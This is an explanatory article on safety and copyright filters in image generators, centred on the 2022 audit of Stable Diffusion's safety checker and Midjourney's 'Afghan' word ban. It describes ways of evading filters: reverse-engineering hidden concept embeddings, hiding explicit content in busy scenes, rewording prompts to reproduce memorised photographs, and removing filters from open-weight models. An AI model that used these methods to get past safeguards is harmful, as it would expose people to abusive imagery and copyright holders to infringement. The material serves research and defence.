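# Input filters in image generators, their circumvention, and memorised copyrighted images

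## How image generators are filtered and how they memorise

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known ones include Stable Diffusion (released to the public by Stability AI in 2022), Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL·E series and its successors inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week.

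Companies that run image generators use filters to refuse some requests. An input filter checks the prompt, or a picture the user uploads, before the system generates anything. An output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. Companies first built these filters to block nudity and violence, and have since extended them to copyrighted photographs and cartoon characters. Copyright poses a further problem because generators learn from enormous collections of web images and memorise some of them closely enough to reproduce them. A filter can stop such a picture from reaching the user, but it doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

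### From prompt to picture

When a user enters a prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk", the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then converts the tokens into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that similar content gets similar numbers. Stable Diffusion normally uses a sequence of 77 tokens (Kim and No, 2026, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*). The software cuts off longer prompts and pads shorter ones with filler tokens.

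The picture itself begins as noise. Diffusion models, the type to which Stable Diffusion belongs, are "nothing more than image denoisers", in the words of Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. During training, the software takes a clean image x and mixes in random noise ε:

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise) as the step number t rises. The model receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise. To generate a picture, the software starts with an array of random numbers and has the model remove a little noise at a time until an image remains. At each step, the embeddings of the prompt steer the removal towards an image that matches the prompt, such as a lighthouse. Because the starting noise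 is random, the same prompt normally gives a different lighthouse each time.

Most diffusion models now work on a compressed version of the image instead of on its pixels, according to Shirvani's survey *Image Generation Models* (2026). FLUX, a widely used open model, replaces the older denoising network with a transformer (the architecture behind chatbots) and follows a straight path from noise to image, which takes fewer steps, as *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes. In 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o, a change that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) contrasts with the earlier DALL·E models. These differences have a limited effect on filtering, because the systems still take in text and produce a finished picture.

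### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

Many filters use CLIP, a model with one encoder for text and another for images. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so software can compare a sentence directly with a picture.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which shows how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the results and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, the caption "a dog on a beach" might be (4, 3), a photograph of a dog on a beach (3, 4), and a scan of a tax form (−3, 4). Each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The caption and the photograph score (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the caption and the tax form score (4×−3 + 3×4) /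 25 = 0. Real embeddings contain more numbers (Nasr and colleagues used 512 per image), but the calculation is the same.

To build a filter from this, a developer stores the embedding of something forbidden and picks a threshold. Anything that scores above the threshold counts as a match.

A high CLIP score shows that two images have similar content, but not that one copies the other. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared ten models on their ability to find the source of an image. The models included CLIP and SSCD, a copy detector that scores how likely one image is to be a copy of another. In one test, they cut objects or backgrounds out of photographs, altered them and pasted them into other photographs. SSCD scored 67 out of 100 at finding the original, and CLIP scored 20. In another, a diffusion model painted a new picture around a small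 square of an old one, and SSCD scored 96 and CLIP 9. CLIP did better on a general test of finding images with related content, scoring 62 to SSCD's 31. Adding photographs to the list used by a CLIP-based nudity filter therefore does not make it a good detector of copied photographs.

### Where a filter can act

The simplest check is a prompt blocklist, a list of banned words or phrases. The system refuses any prompt that contains one before the prompt reaches the text encoder. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image-generator safety, includes a keyword filter with 440 entries for logos, 202 for political figures and 198 for cartoon characters, but only about 20 for most kinds of violent or sexual content. The first three categories have more entries because they consist of proper names, each of which must be listed separately. Even so, 198 entries leave out nearly all cartoon characters.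 The filter also misses prompts that describe a character without naming it.

A prompt classifier is a model trained to judge whether a prompt is allowed based on its meaning rather than its exact words. One of the classifiers in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* takes CLIP's text embeddings as input, so a paraphrase of a forbidden request should have an embedding close to the original's. But the classifier judges only the text, before the image exists, and the same text could produce many different images because generation starts from random noise.

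Some systems also use a language model to reword or expand the prompt, which may remove a name or add details that the user never typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that turns a basic prompt into a researched image, using web search where it helps. Rewriting is not strictly a filter, since it refuses no requests, but it can let unchecked text reach the generator unless the system checks the prompt again afterwards.

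An output filter checks the finished image. This takes more computation than filtering the input, because the system has to generate an image before it can reject it, but the filter checks what the user would see. It may be a classifier for a broad category such as gore, or a copy detector that compares the image with stored protected originals. Current commercial systems combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that screens each request before it reaches the generator, and a second model that checks the text and any uploaded picture, and then the generated image.

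### How a good filter still gets most refusals wrong

A filter produces a false negative when it lets forbidden content through and a false positive when it blocks permitted content. In a hypothetical example, users send 1,000,000 prompts, 1% of which break the rules. The filter catches 95% of those and blocks 2% of the permitted prompts.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the rules | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
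| Permitted prompts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All prompts | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 refusals are correct, about a third. The filter performs well by ordinary standards, but innocent prompts outnumber forbidden ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more wrong refusals than correct ones. The proportion of correct refusals falls further when forbidden prompts are rarer. If only 0.1% of prompts broke the rules, fewer than 5% of the same filter's refusals would be correct. A filter that protects a single photographer's work is probably in that position, because so few users ask for that work.

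Moving the threshold does not help much, because a stricter filter that lets fewer forbidden prompts through also blocks more innocent ones. At the invented rates and 4 billion requests a week, the filter would let through 2 million forbidden prompts and refuse 79 million innocent ones.

Companies tend to publish how often their filters miss unsafe images, but not how often those filters block permitted requests. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of test prompts written to break its rules led the larger of its two 2.5 models to produce an unsafe image that the safeguards would have missed. The same card has no figure for permitted requests that the safeguards refuse. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether a low miss rate means that the filter is accurate or that it blocks too much.

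### Memorisation and replication

A model has memorised a training image if it retains the image closely enough to reproduce it. Replication occurs when a memorised image, or a recognisable part of one, appears in an output. A model may memorise an image without replicating it, because no user's prompt brings it out. Somepalli and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 and noted that researchers had no agreed definition of memorisation.

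Nasr and colleagues offered a strict definition of memorisation. They call a training image extractable if some efficient procedure, without access to that image, can get the model to produce a picture within a set distance of it. To measure distance, they take the difference between the two images at each pixel value, square it, average the squares and take the square root, which gives a result from 0 for identical images to 1. An image counts as memorised if it is extractable and has no more than k near-duplicates in the training data, where the researcher chooses k. By this measure, Stable Diffusion reproduced a Wikipedia portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz at a distance of 0.031. It also produced an entirely recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but this did not count as memorised because the nearest training photographs were all more than 0.3 away.

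Few images count as memorised under the strict definition. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, and looked for captions that kept producing the same picture even though each generation started from different random noise. They recovered just over a hundred near-identical copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined.

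Somepalli and colleagues defined a picture as containing replicated content if any object in it, in the foreground or the background, appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as a flip or a shift in colour. They excluded similarity of style, partly because courts do not usually treat it as infringement. Their definition includes partial copies, which a whole-image distance overlooks. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews work reporting that partial copies are also harder to detect and prevent. Any rate of copying depends heavily on which definition the researchers used.

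Repetition in the training data is one cause of memorisation, and deduplication, the removal of repeated images before training, reduces it. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, reports that deduplication cut the number of potentially memorised images to a fifth in small models trained for the test.

The prompt matters too. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of a whole sentence in a single embedding, at the marker that ends the text. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts by repeating that marker, so the generator receives dozens of near-copies of that embedding. When Kim and No blanked out the embeddings of the prompt's own words, memorised pictures kept their overall structure, but they lost it when only those embeddings were kept. Changing a word before encoding can still change the result, since the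 end-marker embeddings draw on every word, but the word that matters need not be a photographer's name or anything else that a blocklist would contain.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, for memorisation.

### A copied photograph and a new picture of a character

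Copyright holders complain about two kinds of output. The first is a nearly pixel-for-pixel copy of a particular photograph. The second is a picture of a famous cartoon character in a pose and setting that no artist ever drew. As in the Obama example, the subject is recognisable but the picture does not copy any single original. It may still infringe, because copyright can protect the character as well as the individual drawings.

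A copy detector suits the photograph because it can match the output to the original whatever the prompt was, but someone has to supply the original first. A classifier for forbidden subjects is little use here, since a portrait of a stranger looks like any other permitted portrait. For the character, the copy detector may find nothing to match, but a classifier that can recognise the character has a fair chance of working, and so does a blocklist as long as the user types the name.

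### The claim of 2023

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion includes detectors for inappropriate images, and that developers can re-purpose such detectors to block known copyrighted works. They gave the example of Midjourney, which had barred its users from generating photography by Steve McCurry. But they said such filters are easy to circumvent and that "these band-aid solutions do not mitigate copying behavior at large". They thought deleting whole concepts from the model was more promising but impractical for billions of varied images, because someone would have to list everything to delete.

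The paper's experiments deal with captions and duplicated images, not filters, so its 2023 verdict on filters was an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The evidence for it was also indirect. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), one of the two works the paper cites on circumvention, tested a filter for sexual images. That leaves open how easily users can get around a filter aimed at a known photograph, and whether filters reduce accidental copying when nobody tries to evade them.

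The passage also calls both of its examples "input filtering", but only Midjourney's ban, which acted on what users typed, was an input filter. Stable Diffusion's checker is an output filter, because it compares the CLIP embedding of the finished image with those of 17 forbidden concepts. The mistake affects the argument because the two kinds of filter fail for different reasons. An input filter misses a copy whenever an innocuous prompt produces one, whereas an output filter examines the image itself and misses a copy only if it has no record of the original or cannot match the two.

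## Stable Diffusion's image checker and the 2022 audit

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 as a controlled release for researchers and opened it to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the output filter to the public code only three days before the general release and barely documented it. Still, anyone could read the code, which outsiders could not do with DALL·E's filters. Rando and colleagues read the code, tested the filter and presented their audit at a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS 2022.

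### How the checker decides

The checker works in this order:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The software calculates the cosine similarity between that embedding and three stored "special care" embeddings. If any of the three scores passes its threshold, the software makes the next step slightly stricter.
3. The software compares the picture's embedding with 17 more stored embeddings, one for each forbidden concept. Each concept has its own threshold.
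4. If any of the 17 scores passes its threshold, the user gets a black image.

Call the picture's embedding v, the forbidden concepts c₁ to c₁₇ with thresholds t₁ to t₁₇, and the special-care concepts s₁ to s₃ with thresholds u₁ to u₃. The checker blacks out the picture if, for at least one i,

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

where a = 0.01 if cos(v, sⱼ) > uⱼ for at least one j, and a = 0 otherwise. This is the rule in the code itself, Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023). The audit's appendix prints the two values of a the wrong way round.

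The 17 concept embeddings come from words rather than pictures. The embedding of the word "nude" should lie fairly near that of a nude photograph. The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22, out of a maximum of 1. They are this low because CLIP seldom gives a picture and its caption a high score even when they match well, which left the developers only a narrow range in which to set them. If a picture scores 0.185 for a concept with a threshold of 0.19, it normally gets through. If the picture is also near a special-care concept, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker blocks it.

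People chose these numbers by hand. According to a comment in the code, developers can raise *a* to get a stronger filter, but this also blocks more harmless images. Drawing on earlier work in content moderation, Boykis writes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that moderation lists can be "miles long" and that the filter's list of 17 concepts is a very small start.

### What the 17 concepts were

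The developers published the concepts only as embeddings, which appeared in the code as 17 rows of numbers. As with a scrambled password, software can test whether something matches an embedding of this kind, but nobody can read the original from it. Rando and colleagues instead guessed the concepts by running long lists of English words through the same CLIP encoder and looking for embeddings that matched the stored ones. The computation took about a minute on a rented graphics card. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored embeddings. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts referred to children.

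The auditors later learned that a plain list of the words was already in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. Nothing linked the list to the checker, and the developers had not mentioned it when someone asked them directly what the concepts were. The list confirmed that the guesses were right or nearly right.

The list had no entry for violence, gore, self-harm or hatred. The auditors found that the checker did not stop violent pictures. No threshold could have changed that, because the software had nothing to compare those pictures with. The checker also did not limit realistic pictures of real people in invented situations, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time.

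This gap accounts for some of the checker's later poor scores. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming project, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe, and the paper warns that the checker mainly looks for sexual content. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then compared three automatic tools with those labels. OpenAI's moderation service agreed with the people on 89.2% of the images, an academic classifier on 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's checker on 59.0%. Random guessing would agree on about 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to the checker because the researchers also counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe, but a developer who used it as a general safety filter would have got the same result.

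Other classifiers of the period had narrow lists too. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) collected about 10,000 real and AI-generated images and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories. It compared this checker and four other conventional classifiers with three vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a picture. Most of the conventional classifiers covered only a few of the categories. The vision-language models recognised a wider range, because a developer can describe a new category to them in a sentence. Even so, average performance was much better on sexual and shocking images than on hate, harassment and self-harm.

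### One score for the whole picture

The missing categories would have been easy to add. Giving each picture a single embedding causes a harder problem, which affects the concepts that the checker does cover.

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, the first for explicit content and the second for everything else in the picture. The forbidden concept is (1, 0), so a picture's cosine similarity to it is the first number divided by the length of the picture's embedding. A picture filled by an explicit subject might be (8, 6), which has length √(8² + 6²) = 10 and scores 0.80. If the same subject takes up only a small part of a busy scene, the first number is still 8 but the second might rise to 15, so the length is 17 and the score falls to 0.47. A harmless photograph of swimmers on a beach might be (3, 4), which scores 0.60.

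| Picture | Embedding | Score | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit subject fills the frame | (8, 6) | 0.80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Same subject in a busy scene | (8, 15) | 0.47 | Let through | Blocked |
| Swimmers on a beach | (3, 4) | 0.60 | Let through | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.70, the checker misses the busy scene. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 blocks the scene but also blocks the beach. No threshold separates the two correctly, because the harmless picture has the higher score. Real embeddings do not divide so neatly into explicit content and everything else, but Rando and colleagues gave the same explanation for what they observed. In one of their tests, explicit pictures of this sort got past the checker about half the time. They suspected that the stricter special-care tier had the same weakness, which a 0.01 change in the threshold could do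 little to fix.

A person would call the busy scene explicit however small the offending part was. The checker is supposed to enforce a rule against forbidden content anywhere in the picture, but its score reflects how much the picture as a whole resembles that content.

The auditors suggested splitting each picture into objects and checking them one by one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. They also thought that an input filter on the prompt would make evasion harder. They did not discuss that checking objects separately could flag more harmless pictures. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects and each picture contains ten, it will wrongly flag nearly 10% of harmless pictures, assuming that the errors are independent.

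### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. The auditors generated 15 innocuous images of Donald Trump in swimwear, and the checker blacked out 8 of them. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actor Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, so swimwear alone can't explain the blocking. The blocked images exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw" (short for "not safe for work", a warning label for explicit material online), and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+".

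Those three terms are labels that people attach to web pages, and none of them describes anything visible. CLIP learned from captions on the web, so it may well have linked the terms to subjects that often appeared alongside such labels. This explanation is a guess, and 15 images is a small sample, but a difference of 8 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance. The checker also flagged abstract pictures with no recognisable subject. Boykis asked for a picture of dolphins and got a black image.

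Users cannot find out why the checker blocked an image. The code calculates which concepts matched and by how much, but returns only a yes or no. The accompanying message suggests trying a different prompt or seed. This is reasonable advice when so many refusals are mistakes, but it helps people making forbidden requests just as much.

Larger samples give a rough idea of how often the black image appears in ordinary use. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports 4,620 black images, or 1.76% of a collection generated from terms such as "soccer ball" and "frame buffer". The checker wrongly blocked pictures of a "system clock" and let some sexual pictures through. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), a study of demographic bias, used ordinary captions as prompts and found that 36 of 4,614 images were flagged, about 0.8%. Pictures involving women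 were more likely to be flagged. The results do not show whether the generator made more explicit pictures of women or the checker was more likely to label pictures of women explicit. Neither paper reports how many of its black images were errors, so neither gives a false positive rate.

Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, cited the checker's high false positive rate as a reason for using other classifiers. Other researchers have kept using the checker to measure safety. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) uses it to calculate a "safety rate", and by that measure a violent picture can count as safe. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that nudity detectors in current research still mistake swimwear and sports clothing for harmful content. A developer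 who tunes a model to satisfy such a detector will suppress harmless pictures. The paper adds that a picture that has dissolved into noise may also get a good safety score.

Leng and colleagues ran into that last problem with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a later release. Given 50 complicated unsafe prompts, the larger version produced garbled images 80% of the time, and still did so 75.5% of the time when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. The moderation service classed almost all the garbled images from unsafe prompts as safe. Newer models that combine a language model with image generation interpreted the prompts correctly and produced the images described. Older generators appeared safe partly because they failed to follow instructions, and output filters now have to catch more unsafe images.

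### The argument over the hidden list

Rando and colleagues sent their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the people who had integrated the model into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Both groups acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to spare users reading explicit terms. Rando and colleagues accepted this as a valid concern but thought the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweighed it.

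In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, natolambert writes that the developers hid the concepts for a different reason, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. A company can protect readers by putting the list behind a link with a warning, but to keep out attackers it has to keep the list secret. This list stayed secret for a matter of weeks.

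The auditors countered the security argument by citing the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works. Secrecy gave the checker little protection, because anyone could download the embeddings and test guesses against them for as long as they liked, and the weakness of whole-image scores can be exploited without knowing the concepts. Secrecy did more to hinder honest developers than attackers. Someone building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could not learn from the documentation that the filter ignored violence, and so had no reason to add a filter for it. The auditors also worried that a hidden list could conceal censorship, and they made the same complaint about OpenAI, which had described DALL·E's filter only in general terms.

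Secrecy is easier to justify when the filter runs on a company's own servers, because an outsider can't copy the list and has to send in requests one at a time, which the company can count and limit. Even then, the company could publish the categories it checks without the exact terms. For Stable Diffusion, a single sentence saying that the checker looked only for sexual content would have prevented most of the harm that the auditors described, without showing users any explicit words.

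Besides documentation, the 2022 audit recommended that developers keep a public, regularly updated record of each filter's known failures, as the software industry does for security flaws, and name a contact to whom outsiders can report new ones. It also recommended releasing models in stages, so that problems are found before the general public has access. It argued that safety is easier to build in from the start than to add afterwards, and that removing sensitive material from the training data is probably much more effective than any output filter. The audit did not test this last claim, but it is plausible because a model that has seen little explicit material should have more difficulty producing it.

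### What the checker would need to recognise a copyrighted picture

Somepalli and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could use this checker against copyrighted works. For a famous cartoon character, a developer would only need to store the embedding of the character's name as an eighteenth concept and choose a threshold. This has a fair chance of working because CLIP learned from captions, which often name characters. However, the checker would still have its existing faults. A character in the corner of a crowded scene would score low, and some harmless cartoon animals would score high.

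Detecting a particular photograph would require a different design. No word or phrase identifies the photograph, so the developer would have to store an embedding of it and compare that with the embedding of each generated image. The developer would also have to replace CLIP with a copy detector such as SSCD and compare regions as well as whole images, because a whole-image comparison can miss a small copied area, just as the nudity checker misses small explicit details.

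Storing a large list is manageable, since a million embeddings of 768 numbers take up about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. False matches are a bigger problem. Suppose each stored photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a given new picture. If these errors are independent, a list of 17 photographs would almost never flag a harmless picture, but a list of a million would flag about 63% of them. A copy detector for a large catalogue therefore has to be far more precise than a nudity filter with 17 entries, and a stricter threshold will miss more altered copies.

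The auditors' preferred remedy, curating the training data, is also harder for copyrighted photographs than for nudity. A classifier can find most nudity in a training set because nudity looks different from other content. To remove a copyrighted photograph, someone again has to supply the original and then find every copy of it. Otherwise, anyone who runs the generator without the checker can still obtain the photographs it memorised.

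### Filters on open-weight models

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, which means its developers published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The checker is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave the checker out without affecting the generator. In 2022, Boykis noted that people with a suitable graphics card could run a version of the model with no filter, while the version in Hugging Face's software included one.

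Later developers, most clearly Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, have widened the filters and added legal obligations to use them. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, a page on a 2025 model from the company, says that its code repository includes filters for illegal or infringing content. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* says that the successor has filters for explicit and copyright-infringing material at both input and output. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or have a person review the images, and the company says it may contact known operators at random to check compliance.

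According to a description on DEV Community, a site for programmers, a packaged version of the FLUX filter uses a vision-language model, Pixtral-12B, to look for explicit content, copyright concerns and public figures. This model can answer questions about a picture, so the developer no longer needs a fixed embedding for every forbidden subject. It may recognise a well-known character but is less likely to identify an obscure photograph as copyrighted.

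The licence is binding, but the software doesn't enforce it. The sample code on the FLUX.2 [dev] page generates a picture and saves it without a separate filtering step. Visitors to the official page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, must accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading anything, but another company has republished the same weights under the same terms without that requirement. Random checks can reach only the operators that Black Forest Labs knows about.

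Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that people can run open-weight models without appropriate safeguards and that a developer cannot withdraw every copy after release. The company therefore also tries to change the model itself, as Rando and colleagues recommended. It removes explicit material from the training data and then trains the model further to suppress certain concepts. In tests with nearly 4,000 prompts, which the company commissioned from the firm Cinder, this further training cut successful attempts to produce abusive sexual imagery by 77% to 98%, depending on the model. These safeguards remain when an operator leaves out the filter. The tests did not measure whether someone could undo them by retraining the model, nor did they cover copyright.

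An episode from July 2026 shows how little control a developer keeps over an open-weight model after releasing it. Microsoft had released an image generator of this kind, Mage-Flow, with a content filter built into its code. In *Content filter is utterly broken*, a user complained that the filter refused a harmless request but accepted a shortened version, which produced an unrequested nude picture. The user then disabled the filter, and the original request produced an unobjectionable image. This is one person's experience with one prompt, but it includes a false positive, a false negative and the removal of the filter in a single afternoon. Microsoft's model has since disappeared from Hugging Face, for reasons that are not public. M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, has re-uploaded an unaltered copy there, as the model's licence allows.

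## Midjourney's ban on the word "Afghan"

Midjourney runs its image generator on its own servers, so users can't remove its filters as they can with Stable Diffusion. By February 2023, the company was using an input filter to stop people from obtaining copies of Steve McCurry's famous photograph "Afghan Girl".

McCurry took the portrait near Peshawar, Pakistan, in 1984. It shows Sharbat Gula, a 12-year-old Afghan refugee, and appeared on the cover of *National Geographic* in June 1985. Such a famous picture probably occurs many times in any large collection of web images, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Outsiders cannot check how many copies Midjourney's training data contained. According to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said the company had never talked publicly about its model and would not.

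The copying itself is better documented. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) prints a Midjourney image that it describes as a successful reproduction of the photograph "Afghan Girl". An artist who spoke to the news site Aftermath about Midjourney's later copying of films also recalled earlier "regurgitation" of "Afghan Girl" and the *Mona Lisa*.

### What Midjourney banned

Accounts of the ban differ. Wen and colleagues write that Midjourney refused any prompt containing the substring "Afghan" because of a copyright issue with the photograph. Somepalli and colleagues mention a broader ban on McCurry's photography, citing David Chess's blog post "Some light infringement?" from 16 December 2022.

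A substring filter for "Afghan" blocks any prompt containing those letters, so it would stop the photograph's title and also the word "Afghanistan", but it would let through a prompt that gave only McCurry's name. A ban on his name would stop that prompt but allow the title and "Afghanistan".

The evidence for the word ban is stronger, because Wen and colleagues give the exact string and worked with Midjourney directly. The reported ban on McCurry's photography may be the same measure, described more loosely. The two papers are not independent, since Micah Goldblum, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein worked on both. Neither paper cites a statement from Midjourney, and Wen and colleagues' only reference for the ban is Wikipedia's article on the photograph. Copyright is a plausible motive, but that explanation comes from the researchers, not the company.

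Midjourney later lifted its ban on the word "Afghan". For PetaPixel's *I Recreated the Most Iconic Photos of All Time With AI* (2024), a writer used the word in a prompt, and Midjourney version 6 produced a picture that the writer called "scarily close" to McCurry's. The writer also found that Midjourney accepted any name.

A later count supports the same conclusion. PetaPixel's *The Most Prompted Photographers on AI Image Generator Midjourney Revealed* (2025) reports that the company Kapwing searched Midjourney's chat server for prompts naming photographers and found 3,077 for McCurry and 46,791 for Annie Leibovitz. This evidence is weaker because the article does not specify the period covered or whether Midjourney carried out the prompts.

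### The same photograph without the word

Wen and colleagues studied automatic ways of writing prompts and discussed filters only briefly. They obtained the photograph from Midjourney again with a prompt that did not contain the banned word. They also found that banning more words did not stop them.

The researchers' discussion of filters covers one photograph and gives no success rate. They were also trying to get past the filter, so their result does not show how often an ordinary user would do so by accident.

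PetaPixel's 2024 test was closer to ordinary use. The writer tried to recreate 11 famous photographs with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, making no more than two attempts at each and mostly leaving out the names of the photographer, the subject and the picture. For at least six, at least one generator produced a version that the writer considered recognisable or close, though none was a perfect copy. The prompts described the scenes in some detail, so a model that had not been trained on the originals might also have produced something similar.

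Naming a photograph did not guarantee a copy either. When the writer prompted Midjourney with Henri Cartier-Bresson's name and a reference to his picture of a man jumping over a puddle, the result was "comically bad". A ban on Cartier-Bresson's name would have blocked that harmless failure, but not the photographs that the generators approximated from prompts that contained no name.

### Why a word list cannot be complete

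Let M be the set of all prompts that lead a model to reproduce a particular photograph. Because generation starts from random noise, "lead to" here means that the copy appears with at least some chosen probability. Let L be the blocklist, and let B(L) be the set of prompts that contain at least one entry from L. The filter stops every prompt in M only if

M ⊆ B(L)

Every prompt that produces the copy must contain at least one banned entry. To avoid false positives, the filter must also block no prompts outside M, so a perfect list requires B(L) = M.

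Suppose a model has memorised a photograph of a lighthouse on an invented island called Skerry Rock, and users send only four prompts:

| Prompt | Result without a filter | Ban on "Skerry" | Ban on "Skerry" and "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the Skerry Rock lighthouse" | Copy | Blocked | Blocked |
| "a striped lighthouse in a storm" | Copy | Let through | Blocked |
| "a map of Skerry Rock" | New picture | Blocked | Blocked |
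| "a lighthouse at dusk" | New picture | Let through | Blocked |

The set M contains the first two prompts. Banning "Skerry" misses one of them and wrongly blocks the map. Also banning "lighthouse" catches both prompts in M, but the filter then refuses every prompt in the example. Banning "striped" instead of "lighthouse" would handle the second and fourth prompts correctly, but it would also wrongly block a request for a striped cat.

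With real prompts the mismatch is far worse, because the two sets depend on different things. A prompt belongs to B(L) because of its letters, but it belongs to M because of its embedding. If E is the text encoder and R is the region of embeddings from which the model reproduces the photograph, then

M = {p : E(p) ∈ R}

R may include a title, a description and a translation that have no words in common. It may also include some strings that make little sense to a human reader, so a moderator can't complete the list by thinking of synonyms.

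There are also too many possible prompts to check them all. An encoder with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them led to the photograph, M would still contain about 10¹⁷ prompts of that length.

A blocklist does not need a separate entry for each of these prompts, because one banned word blocks every prompt that contains it. But once the list includes the obvious names, the prompts that still get through consist mostly of ordinary words, so each further entry blocks more innocent requests. A developer could guarantee M ⊆ B(L) by banning every word and every letter, but the generator would refuse everything.

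Wen and colleagues suspected that "only complete feature-based content detectors" might solve the problem. Features are properties that a model computes from a text or an image, such as embeddings. These detectors could check the prompt, as later input filters like Latent Guard do, or the finished picture.

The researchers suggested this but did not test it. They support it by citing the 2022 audit of Stable Diffusion's checker. That checker is itself a feature-based detector, and it missed explicit details in busy scenes, so their condition that the detector be "complete" is demanding.

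### Innocent requests that word lists block

If Midjourney's ban worked as Wen and colleagues describe, it blocked many requests that had nothing to do with McCurry's portrait, such as those for the mountains of Afghanistan or an Afghan hound.

Midjourney's bans on medical words also blocked harmless requests. In early 2023 it refused prompts with words such as "placenta", "uterine" and "cervix", as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023). Julia Rockwell, a data analyst, had wanted a cheerful picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend who studies the organ. The Intercept's reporter asked for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse, and Midjourney replied that the word "abortion" was banned. It also drew a stethoscope for the reporter but refused the word "speculum",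 the name of a standard gynaecological instrument.

The list did not reliably block the images it was meant to prevent. The Intercept reports that the filter blocked one medical request, for a harmless picture of an organ, but a slightly altered version got through and produced nudity and injuries.

Midjourney banned pictures of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2022, and he was the only world leader on its list, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). PetaPixel asked Midjourney for a portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters and received one. When it put Xi's name in the same prompt, Midjourney replied that the phrase "President Xi" was banned.

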